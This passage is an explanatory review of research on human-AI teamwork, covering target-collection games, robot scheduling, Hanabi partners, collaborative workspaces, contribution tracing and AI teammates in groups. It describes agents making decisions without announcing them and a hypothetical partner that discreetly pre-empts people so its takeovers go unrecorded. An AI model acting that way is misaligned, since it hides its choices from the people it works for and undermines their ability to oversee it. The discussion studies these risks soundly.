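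A model based on the features in the table correctly predicted 62 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back from it, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model based on the questionnaire was much more accurate, at 84 per cent with few targets and 81 per cent with many. With few targets, the most informative ratings were whether the bot and the person were a team and whether they had similar playing styles. With many, they were how fun and how easy the bot was to play with. But people filled in the questionnaire immediately before choosing, and someone who has just rated one bot as more fun is unlikely to pick the other. The less accurate model is probably more useful to a designer, because it is based on things an agent can be built to change.

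### What consideration cost

In the abstract of their preprint's October 2025 revision, Mayer and colleagues still claim that considerate design can make an AI more likeable "without reducing performance". With up to 15 targets, the claim holds for Omit, the considerate agent whose teams performed as well as the Ignorant agent's. In Omit's teams, the person's contribution rose by at least as much as the AI's fell.

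With at most five targets, teams with the Ignorant agent performed best and teams with Omit came a close second. Teams with the Bottom-Feeder, the most popular agent at that limit, did worse than both. A designer could therefore get most of the popularity with a very small loss in performance by choosing Omit, but "without reducing performance" is too strong for this condition, where targets are scarce and people and AI agents compete most.

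The considerate agents also had an advantage over most partners, because the software gave them the target the person had clicked and they didn't have to infer it. The experiment therefore measured how much the team loses when the AI yields to a known intention, but didn't test what happens when the AI infers the wrong intention and yields to that.

An example shows how much this could matter. Two targets are crossing the arena, one worth 10 points and the other 4, and each player has time to catch only one. The person is equally likely to go for either, since the 4-point target may be closer. If both players go for the same target, the AI, which is faster, catches it, and the person has no time to reach the other.

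The Ignorant agent always takes the 10. If the person wanted the 4, the team gets 14. If the person wanted the 10, the agent takes it, the 4 escapes and the team gets 10. The team averages 12, of which the person scores 2. An agent that knows the person's target takes the other one, so the team always gets 14 and the person averages 7.

An agent that has to guess also gets 14 for the team when it is right. When it is wrong, it avoids the target that nobody is chasing and steals the one the person wants. The team then gets either 4 or 10, an average of 7. If the guess is right with probability p, the team's average is:

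14p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + 7p

This is higher than the Ignorant agent's 12 only if p is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

| Agent | Team's average | Person's average | Chance of a steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the person's target | 14 | 7 | 0% |
| Guesses, right 84% of the time | 12.9 | 5.9 | 16% |
| Guesses, right 71% of the time | 12.0 | 5.0 | 29% |
| Guesses, right 60% of the time | 11.2 | 4.2 | 40% |
| Ignorant | 12 | 2 | 50% |

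The robot that Fang and colleagues tested in simulation was right 84 per cent of the time overall and 71 per cent of the time with operators who moved ambiguously. In this example, considering the person gives the team a clear gain at 84 per cent accuracy but no gain at 71 per cent. At 60 per cent, the team loses points, although the person still scores twice as much as they would beside the Ignorant agent.

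The example is a severe case because one wrong guess wastes a whole target. With 15 targets in the arena, an agent that wrongly avoided one would usually find another nearby. Errors should hurt the team most when targets are scarce, and in the experiment yielding already reduced team performance slightly under that condition.

### Handing the schedule to a robot

An older study seems to show that people want less control. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) asked 24 people to lead a team that built a Lego model. The other members were a robot and a researcher who played a human assistant. The team had to fetch and inspect eight kits of parts, then build each one. The robot could fetch kits but not build them.

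Each participant tried three ways of assigning the work. In one, the participant decided who did every job. In another, they picked their own jobs and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the third, the robot assigned everything. The robot always decided the order of the jobs.

In Gombolay and colleagues' study, people were most willing to work again with the robot that assigned everything, and least willing when they had to assign everything themselves. The researchers had expected people to like the shared arrangement best. The robot's schedules were also faster. The last column is the sum of the average planning and assembly times.

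| Who assigned the jobs | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |
| Shared | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| The person | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |

Letting people choose their own jobs added 22 per cent to the total, and letting them assign everything added 63 per cent. Most of the second increase came from planning. People planned with pen and paper, and only once under each arrangement, so a better interface or practice might reduce the difference considerably. One participant called planning for three workers "a headache". Another, who preferred to keep control, wrote that "there is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers".

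People can dislike drawing up a schedule and still want plenty to do, so these results are easier to reconcile with the target game than they seem. The participants gave up the planning but kept much of the physical work, because the robot couldn't build anything. When they could choose their own jobs, they gave themselves about 12 per cent more work than the robot would have given them, and 11 per cent more when they assigned everyone's jobs.

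Participants may also have taken on the extra work because they did not know how to make good use of a robot, or because they were enjoying a novelty that would wear off. Gombolay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a person in the robot's role, working at the robot's speed. In the shared arrangement, participants then took about 11 per cent less work than the automatic schedule would have given them. A reluctance to depend on a robot might explain the difference between the two experiments, which a general love of work would not.

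The researchers found no reliable relationship between how long people stood idle and which arrangement they preferred, so being busy did not seem to matter much in itself. Some participants suggested a compromise: the robot would assign the jobs, and a person who felt bored or overwhelmed could overrule it. A designer could try this fairly easily in a kitchen, because cooks would need a way to object but the designer would not need to know what each of them enjoys.

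### Rule-based and learned partners in Hanabi

Mayer and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the card game Hanabi as evidence that people prefer partners that follow fixed rules to partners that learned by trial and error, because the rule-based partners are more predictable. In Hanabi, players can see each other's cards but not their own, and they have to play the cards in the right order using a limited supply of hints.

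Some of the same researchers later ran a larger experiment, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). In it, 241 people played four games with one AI agent and four with another, rating the agent's teamwork after each set. The eight types of agent included one that moved at random, two that followed handwritten rules and several that had learned to play.

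The results do not show that people generally prefer agents with handwritten rules. The better of the two rule-based agents got ratings similar to those of a learned agent called Other-Play. Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that discourages private conventions. The simplest of these agents chooses its moves from the facts of the game, without relying on any hidden meaning in its partner's moves. Private conventions may therefore be what people dislike about many learned partners, and a designer can reduce them by changing the training.

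Siu and colleagues also tested whether a designer could predict the ratings without involving people. With the random agent excluded, the team's score with a human had a correlation of only 0.20 with the teamwork rating, which would explain about 4 per cent of the variation. The correlation was 0.17 for an agent's score with copies of itself, and 0.05 for its average score with a mixed pool of other agents, which was not statistically significant. The variety of an agent's actions correlated most strongly with the rating, at 0.30.

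Building a reward from these correlations would be risky. Without the random agent, only seven types of agent remain, each with one average value per measure. Hundreds of people supplied ratings, but the comparison between agents depends on just seven points. Anything that happens to differ between the popular and unpopular agents will look like a cause of their popularity.

Participants could also press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed an AI playing a card, 43 per cent came after the AI played a card despite having enough information to rule it out as unplayable. In games between AI agents, such moves made up about 1 per cent of the total or less. People seem to notice obvious blunders and hold them against a partner, even when the team's score is good.

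Predictability matters in physical tasks too. *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (2022) reports that people preferred to keep working with robot teams that made their division of labour easy to read over teams that put efficiency first. But unpredictability doesn't explain why the Ignorant agent was so unpopular in the target game. People could see that it was going for their target, and they said they understood its intentions about as well as they understood the other agents'.

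Studies of Hanabi can't show how much an AI partner should yield, because the players take turns. The AI can waste its own turn or misread a hint, but it can't take the person's turn.

### Warmth and competence

Psychologists often describe first impressions in terms of warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can act on their intentions). *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) applies these ideas to AI agents in a game called Coins. Two players of different colours collect coins in a small room, and every coin matches one player's colour. In the standard version, a player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

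The researchers trained selfish agents, which collected everything, and prosocial ones, which mostly left the other player's coins alone. They also made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its moves with random ones. Across three studies, 501 people played with these agents.

In the first study, each step up in an agent's perceived warmth multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by 2.2. Each step up in perceived competence multiplied them by 0.78, so people tended to prefer agents they considered less able. Impressions of warmth and competence together explained 44 per cent of the variation in preferences, compared with 36 per cent for the person's own score.

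McKee and colleagues had not expected competence to count against an agent, but people preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilful one. The rules of the game may explain part of this, because a skilful selfish agent takes more of the other player's coins, and that player loses 2 points per theft. The result does not show that people prefer incompetent partners in general, since ratings of competence had no clear effect on choices in either direction in the target game.

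In the third study, people played one round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. Warmth again predicted their choice better than their scores did, while competence made no significant difference. This supports the finding from the target game, where people only said which agent they preferred and did not have to play with it again.

One participant described a prosocial agent as "too nice" and said it made them feel bad, so they tried not to take many of its points. A partner that always gives way might make some people uncomfortable. Mayer and colleagues did not test such a partner, since even their most considerate agents kept collecting targets of their own.

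### Why the studies disagree

Flat pay can't fully explain why people's preferences for partners don't simply follow the score. In the target game, people earned the same whatever the team scored, so choosing a considerate partner cost them nothing. But the Hanabi players earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, and the Coins players also earned money for points. In both games, some other measures were still a better guide to preferences than the score.

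Money may have had some effect in Coins. In the second study, McKee and colleagues changed the rules so that nobody could lose points, and cut the payment from 10 cents a point to 2. People's scores then explained 21 per cent of the variation in their preferences, down from 36 per cent. The average bonus stayed at about $7, so the chance of losing points may have mattered more than the amount of money, but the study changed the rules and the payment per point together.

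None of these experiments measured how many team points people would give up for a more considerate partner. In principle, the preference model could estimate this. If each steal lowered an agent's utility by 0.5, and every 10 points for the team raised it by 0.25, a person would give up to 20 team points to avoid one steal. The real data are too imprecise for this calculation. With few targets, the plausible range for the weight on the person's score ran from −0.28 to 1.08, and the range for the AI's score was similar. To measure the trade-off, researchers would need to make the considerate agent progressively worse for the team and see when people stopped choosing it. The closest evidence so far comes from *Honor of Kings*, where most players preferred an agent trained for human gain even though they lost about one more match in every 20 to 25 with it.

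The stakes were low in all of these studies, so differences in stakes don't explain why people objected to the Ignorant agent but welcomed the robot's schedule. Higher stakes could still matter elsewhere. A firefighter might be glad to let a faster robot take a target if the target were a person in a burning room, but nobody in these experiments faced a situation like that.

The researchers set the overall goal in both cases, asking for a high team score in the target game and a quick, efficient job in the Lego task, so who set the goal doesn't explain the difference either. The two situations differ more in when the machine decided. The robot assigned jobs before anyone had started, so participants had no plan for it to disrupt. The Ignorant agent took targets that people were already chasing. This fits the large weight on steals when targets were scarce. Timing may also help explain why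 the Divide agent was popular when targets were plentiful, since it followed a standing rule about territory and left the person to work undisturbed.

An experiment could test this by having the AI claim its targets before each round, while leaving the person as few points as they would get with the Ignorant agent. If people accepted this, their main objection would be to interruption, but if they still disliked it, they would be objecting to the small share.

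People also have to notice that a partner has displaced them. The target game made this easy by showing both players' scores and the AI's crosshairs. The Lego builders tried all three arrangements, so they could compare the robot's schedule with their own. But a workload difference of about 12 per cent is probably harder to notice than the AI taking a target. In the kitchen study by Biswas and colleagues, agents ignored most of the onions that people put out for them in Counter Circuit, yet people rated those agents as slightly responsive on average.

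This is a problem for designers who rely on people's preferences to keep an AI partner in check. An AI counts as stealing only if the person clicked on the target first. A partner that predicted the click and set off half a second earlier would take the same target without being recorded as stealing, and the person might think they had been slow. Training on people's ratings could reward such a partner for taking over discreetly. To detect this, an evaluator would have to ask people which partner they liked and also check how the points were divided or use a measure such as constructive interdependence.

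## Working with language-model agents on open-ended tasks

In the target game, an AI that pre-empts a person at least takes something the person wanted. When the shared task is a report, a program or an analysis, an AI partner can also decide things the person has never thought about.

Suppose an analyst gives an AI agent a spreadsheet of cycling accidents and asks whether a new junction is dangerous. The junction had 12 accidents last year, four of them with injuries. A typical junction had six, five of them with injuries. The new junction looks more dangerous than usual if the agent counts every accident, but less dangerous if it counts only those with injuries. The agent's answer depends on which count it chooses.

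The analyst had no plan for the minor accidents, so strictly speaking the agent hasn't overridden her. But she would probably have had an opinion if it had asked.

AI agents often crowd out the human contribution in open-ended work because people state only part of their goal at the start and work out some of the rest as they go. The agent can also do a lot before anyone looks at the result. An AI cook makes one visible move at a time, whereas a language-model agent might search the web, write a program and make 50 small decisions between two messages.

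### A workspace without turns

A chatbot and its user take strict turns, which doesn't suit joint work on a document. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) presents a test setting in which either side may act at any time. The person and the agent share a workspace, such as a text editor, and may also have private areas, such as a search window. Either can edit the shared workspace, send several messages in a row or wait. The agent can't watch the screen as a person does, so the software alerts it when the shared workspace or its private area changes, when a message arrives and when nothing has happened for a while.

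The researchers used three tasks: planning a trip, analysing a table of data, and writing the "related work" section of a research paper, which surveys earlier studies. Ninety-nine people completed 150 sessions, 50 for each task, with an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They then compared the joint result with what an agent had produced alone from their opening request.

| Task | Preferred the joint result | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Initiative entropy |
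|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86% | 3.78 | 0.88 |
| Related work | 66% | 3.06 | 0.63 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 4.06 | 0.74 |

These results support keeping the person involved, but the agent working alone had much less information. An agent that has only the opening request never learns, for example, that a traveller dislikes museums, which the traveller could mention during a session. People may also prefer a plan because they helped to make it.

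Initiative entropy measures how evenly the two sides led the conversation. A language model picks out the messages that direct the work or establish a shared understanding. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of these messages that came from each side, then:

H = −p₁ log₂ p₁ − p₂ log₂ p₂

H is 1 when each side led half the time and 0 when one side always led. A 70–30 split gives 0.88, and an 84–16 split gives about 0.63. H doesn't show which side led. In the related-work sessions the person usually led, because they often had firm views about how to organise the papers and had to direct the agent step by step, but the score would have been the same if the agent had given 84 per cent of the directions.

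People were most satisfied with data analysis, even though the agent wrote, ran and interpreted most of the code and they mainly asked further questions. They were least satisfied with the task on which they had the strongest opinions.

Shao and colleagues also found communication failures in 65 per cent of the sessions, such as an agent continuing to work without telling the person what it was doing. In 40 per cent, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by repeating a question the person had already answered. Coordination can also use up the steps available for a task. In simulated travel planning with a limit of 30 steps, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 99 per cent of its plans alone but only 68 per cent with a simulated person. When the agent first had to decide whether to act, send a message or do nothing, its completion rate with the simulated person rose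 to 94 per cent. Newer models may need less help of this kind.

### Tracing each requirement to its source

Knowing who led a conversation does not show who decided what, so Kim, Mindel and colleagues (*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, 2026) built CoTrace, a program that traces each requirement for the finished work back to the messages that led to it. A requirement is the smallest condition that someone could check separately, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a plan for a day out.

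CoTrace uses language models to analyse a conversation in four steps:

1. It identifies the outcomes that the conversation aims at and splits every message into small actions, such as making a request or supplying code. It labels each action as shaping the goal, carrying out the work or neither.
2. It lists the requirements for each outcome and records when someone creates, revises or deletes one.
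3. For each action that might have influenced a requirement, it decides whether the connection is direct, implicit or absent.
4. It converts these judgements into influence scores and adds them up.

The contribution of speaker p to requirement r in role ρ (shaping or carrying out) is:

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

The sum runs over the actions a that p took in that role, and I(a → r) is the influence of action a on the requirement. Suppose a direct connection counts as 1 and an implicit one as 0.5. The agent asks the analyst whether to include accidents without injuries, and she tells it to leave them out. Her reply creates the requirement (1) and the agent's question prompted it (0.5), so she gets two-thirds of the credit. If the agent had instead acted on her vague request and announced that it would leave those accidents out, she would have got one-third.

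An agent might also leave out the accidents without saying so. It would then have made the most important decision in the analysis, but the conversation would contain no explicit requirement to trace.

Kim and colleagues checked a sample of CoTrace's judgements by hand and found over 90 per cent of them accurate. They then applied CoTrace to 638 public conversations from five chat services. Of these, 293 were about writing, 177 programming, 92 data analysis and 76 planning.

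People did 75 to 89 per cent of the work of shaping goals, depending on the type of task, and the models did 96 to 99 per cent of the work of carrying them out. The models' share of the shaping was larger for more specific goals. They rarely set the overall aim, contributed more to sub-goals, and contributed most to individual requirements, such as technical constraints and checks for errors. In data analysis, the models eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

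The researchers classified 30 requirements that users had created after some prompting by the model. In 60 per cent of these cases, the model had produced a draft or other material that led the user to notice something they wanted. A draft can therefore help a person discover their own goal, but whoever writes the first draft also influences what the other person thinks to ask for.

### Agents that decide without saying so

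Kim and colleagues used CoTrace to compare the chat logs with agent logs from Collaborative Gym and found that the agents shaped goals less than the chatbots did, even though agents act more independently.

| Task | Requirements created by the model, chat | Requirements created by the model, agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. The users and models differed between the two sets of logs, which could explain some of the gap. The gap could also arise because agents make just as many decisions but announce fewer of them.

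A simulation by the same researchers gives some support to that explanation. It used the same tasks, with language models playing both the person and the agent. In one version the agent could use its tools at any time, and in the other it had to send a message first. Requiring the message raised the agent's share of requirements from 24.5 to 42.9 per cent. Without this rule, about 71 per cent of the agent's messages just reported what it had already done. The rule may have led the agent to make more decisions, but it probably also revealed some that it would have made anyway. A low score for an agent is therefore weak evidence that the person made the decisions.

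When the simulated user gave only loose directions, the assistant's share of requirements rose from 31 to 70 per cent. People can keep some control over the details by stating them, but this only works for details they have thought of.

Taking a larger part in setting requirements didn't produce better work. The number of requirements created in a session had almost no correlation with output quality (−0.002). The final output met 75 per cent of the assistant's requirements and 63 per cent of the user's. Much of this gap arose because the assistant often introduced a requirement and fulfilled it in the same turn. Excluding those cases, the output met 62 per cent of the assistant's requirements.

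### What people thought they had contributed

Kim and colleagues also asked ten people to plan trips, once with a language model and once with another person. After the session with the model, participants rated on a five-point scale how much each side had contributed. They then looked at CoTrace's analysis of their own conversation and rated the contributions again.

On average, the ten participants lowered their rating of how much of the work they had carried out by 1.8 points and raised their rating of the model's part by 0.5. Nine said the analysis had made them notice something new about the collaboration. One participant agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

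Ratings of who had shaped the goal changed less consistently. Participants changed their rating of their own influence by an average of one point, but some raised it and others lowered it, so the average rating rose by only 0.2. They changed their rating of the model's influence by an average of 1.6 points, and the average rating fell by 0.4. As a group, participants did not conclude that the model had shaped the goal more than they had thought, although several of their comments suggest it.

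The new ratings aren't necessarily more accurate either. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have adjusted their answers towards the numbers on the screen. All ten participants used AI often and were familiar with travel planning, so someone new to both AI and the task might misjudge their own contribution by more.

Even a good record of contributions doesn't settle how much credit a person deserves. In a related test, two graduate students acted as teaching assistants and used CoTrace to review how two students had worked with a language model on an assignment. The evaluators saw broadly similar patterns of use, but for one student, one evaluator gave a mark of zero and the other kept the original 100.

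### Help that interrupts

Proactive coding assistants offer help before the programmer asks. They have to judge what the programmer wants and when to suggest it, because even a useless suggestion takes time to read.

In the trial of Empower, the assistant trained to stop before the next real decision, participants each rejected about 312 suggestions from the ordinary assistant and 191 from Empower. If a programmer spends two seconds looking at each rejected suggestion, that takes more than ten minutes with the ordinary assistant and about six with Empower. Two seconds is a guess, and it doesn't include the time it takes to recover a lost train of thought.

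An assistant could hold its suggestions until the programmer pauses or runs the code. That would interrupt the programmer less, but they might write another 50 lines that depend on a mistake before they hear about it. It seems worth interrupting immediately for an error that would delete data, but a better variable name can wait until the next pause.

People doing other kinds of work also seem to like a partner that doesn't wait for its turn. Shao and colleagues had professional travel planners and data analysts, 20 of each, try Collaborative Gym with and without enforced turns. Seventy per cent of each group preferred the version without them. Average satisfaction without enforced turns was 3.95, compared with 3.55 with them, for travel planning, and 4.25, compared with 3.55, for data analysis.

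The version with turns locked the person out of the workspace while the agent acted, so removing turns also let the person interrupt the agent. One participant liked being able to step in at any time to guide it. The preference therefore doesn't show that participants enjoyed being interrupted by the agent. A proactive assistant that kept editing the file under a programmer's cursor would have the same freedom as this agent, but might leave the programmer less freedom to work.

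### What programmers learn

A programmer who asks for help must first work out what to ask, which takes time but may also teach them something. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how having an AI assistant available affects learning. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Only half had access to a chat assistant, which could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

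*AI assistance coding skills*, a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the other group. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group spent about 23 minutes on the tasks and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

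The largest gap was on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program fails. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably why they did better. People also need debugging skills to check an AI's code, so heavy use of an assistant while learning could leave them less able to supervise it later.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a good deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants in the AI group into six patterns of use.

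| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

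The people who asked only about concepts finished within three minutes of those who delegated everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use AI help and still learn. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. A trial that assigned people to each approach would be more convincing.

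Shen and Tamkin quizzed programmers right after less than an hour of work, so their trial can't show what the programmers would remember after a month, or whether those who delegated would catch up on a real project. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that records of AI use cover the tasks people complete but not what they could do without help, so on this view nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across the population. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because people need to write fewer questions for agents, but their trial didn't test this.

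### An AI teammate in a small group

A partner that does too much can also affect the other people on a team. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes an experiment on this, *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), by Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine. Groups of students had about 18 minutes in a shared chat to decide whether to send a rescue team after a climber stranded near a summit. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, instructed to behave like a fellow student.

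In all 16 groups with an AI, the AI sent more messages than anyone else, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. On a software-based measure of how much each person took up what their teammates had said, students in the AI groups scored 0.065, compared with 0.098 in the all-student groups. Their own ideas also had about a third less influence on the others.

Students in groups with an AI felt less able to share equally in the discussion than students in all-human groups. They also rated their sense of belonging lower on average (4.58 versus 5.27), although this difference was only borderline statistically significant. Across 16 groups, the more an AI dominated the conversation, the less valued its teammates felt (a correlation of −0.52).

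The students responded to one another less, but measures of how much new information they provided and how much meaning each message contained did not differ reliably between the two kinds of group. Counting ideas would therefore have missed the drop in responses.

The AI groups had two students and the others had three, a weakness in the comparison that the researchers acknowledge. People may behave differently when only one other human is present. Adding groups of two students without an AI, or of three students with one, would help separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having fewer humans. The AI was also a small, inexpensive model that talked too much, and a designer could fairly easily tell it to talk less.

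*Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial presented in 2026, also found that students in human-only teams reported learning more from each other and considering ideas more inclusively. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) found that working with AI prompted more positive emotions, and suggests that AI can fill part of the social role of a human colleague. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because someone may enjoy working with an AI and still pay less attention to the person beside them.

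The effect may also change over time, though in the Irvine experiment it was present from the start and stayed constant throughout the session. *Out of sync* (2026) followed groups with an AI teammate for five weeks and reports that people's view of their team's collaboration can improve even while they rate the AI as unhelpful.

### Does keeping the person in improve the result?

A designer might accept all these drawbacks if a person and an AI working together produced the best results. In the largest test so far, a meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They express each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

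People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average performer to about the 70th percentile. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), so the typical team's complementarity ratio was below 1.

The same three researchers had found this pattern in 2024, when most of the AI systems they covered were not generative. People with AI then beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better party by 0.23. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that, in that earlier analysis, combinations did worse than the better party on decision tasks and better on content-creation tasks. They also did better when the person was stronger than the AI, and worse when the AI was stronger.

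The 2026 figure does not support the idea that newer systems are easier to work with. The studies from 2022 and 2023 had offered a possible sign of this, because they showed no overall gain or loss. However, the 2026 figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because the other experiments had not tested the AI alone. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of them probably tested models that are now well behind the best.

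Human-AI teams did better when the person and the AI handled different sub-tasks. This held whether the team was compared with people alone or with the better of the two working alone. The arrangement resembles the kitchen with two stations, where each cook adds soups without delaying the other. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the finding is only an association, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

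People may also need practice working with an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies behind the 2024 result and found that most gave participants little chance to learn, for example by not telling them how their decisions had turned out. The studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results, but the evidence is tentative.

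### The case for handing the work over

As agents get better at a task, a person who checks their work can start to make it worse. Suppose an agent makes the right decision with probability p. A reviewer corrects half of its mistakes, but also wrongly changes 5 per cent of its good decisions. After the review, the proportion of right decisions is:

0.95p + 0.5(1 − p)

| Agent alone | After review | Change |
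|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.0% | +6.0 |
| 90% | 90.5% | +0.5 |
| 98% | 94.1% | −3.9 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but a better agent makes fewer mistakes for the reviewer to catch and more good decisions for the reviewer to change for the worse. In this example, the review stops helping once the agent is correct about 91 per cent of the time. A company that keeps the review beyond that point is paying for a step that makes its work worse, and the customers or patients who depend on that work may reasonably object.

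A review can be worthwhile even if it lowers the share of correct decisions, because some mistakes do more harm than others. In 1,000 decisions by the best agent, the reviewer corrects ten mistakes but spoils 49 good decisions. The review is still worthwhile if each of those mistakes would have done more than five times as much harm as a spoiled decision. That might be true if the agent had deleted a patient record, but not if it had written a clumsy sentence.

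Plenty of people also prefer to delegate. Users of Collaborative Gym were happiest with the task in which the agent did most of the work. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites research in which making people think for themselves before seeing an AI's answer reduced their overreliance on the AI but also made them like it less. An agent that requires people to share the work is a nuisance when they have a dull spreadsheet and want the answer without learning the method.

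Vaccaro and colleagues delegated most of their own study to AI agents, which screened 15,495 titles and abstracts, chose the 420 papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves chose the question, the rules for including a paper and the method of analysis. They checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and had an AI from a different company check another 30. The second AI found no wrong numbers in its sample, but with a sample of only 30, nearly 10 per cent of the remaining papers could still contain errors. The researchers call for larger independent checks.

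Delegating to an AI can also save one person time but leave colleagues to check the work. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites a survey in which 38 per cent of American desk workers said they had received "workslop", or poor AI-generated work, from others. They estimated that dealing with it took 3.4 hours a month.

The argument for delegation is strongest when everyone agrees on what a right answer is and the AI knows it at least as well as the person does. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar point about research, arguing that there is little use in keeping a person "ceremonially" involved. But even a more capable agent can't work out from the spreadsheet alone whether the analyst cares about minor accidents, so her role is to supply information the agent needs rather than to check its arithmetic.

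She can supply that information without doing much of the work. The agent could count the accidents both ways in a few seconds, see that the results differ, and ask her which one she means. If most of its other 50 decisions don't change the conclusion, it can make those itself and list them at the end of the report.
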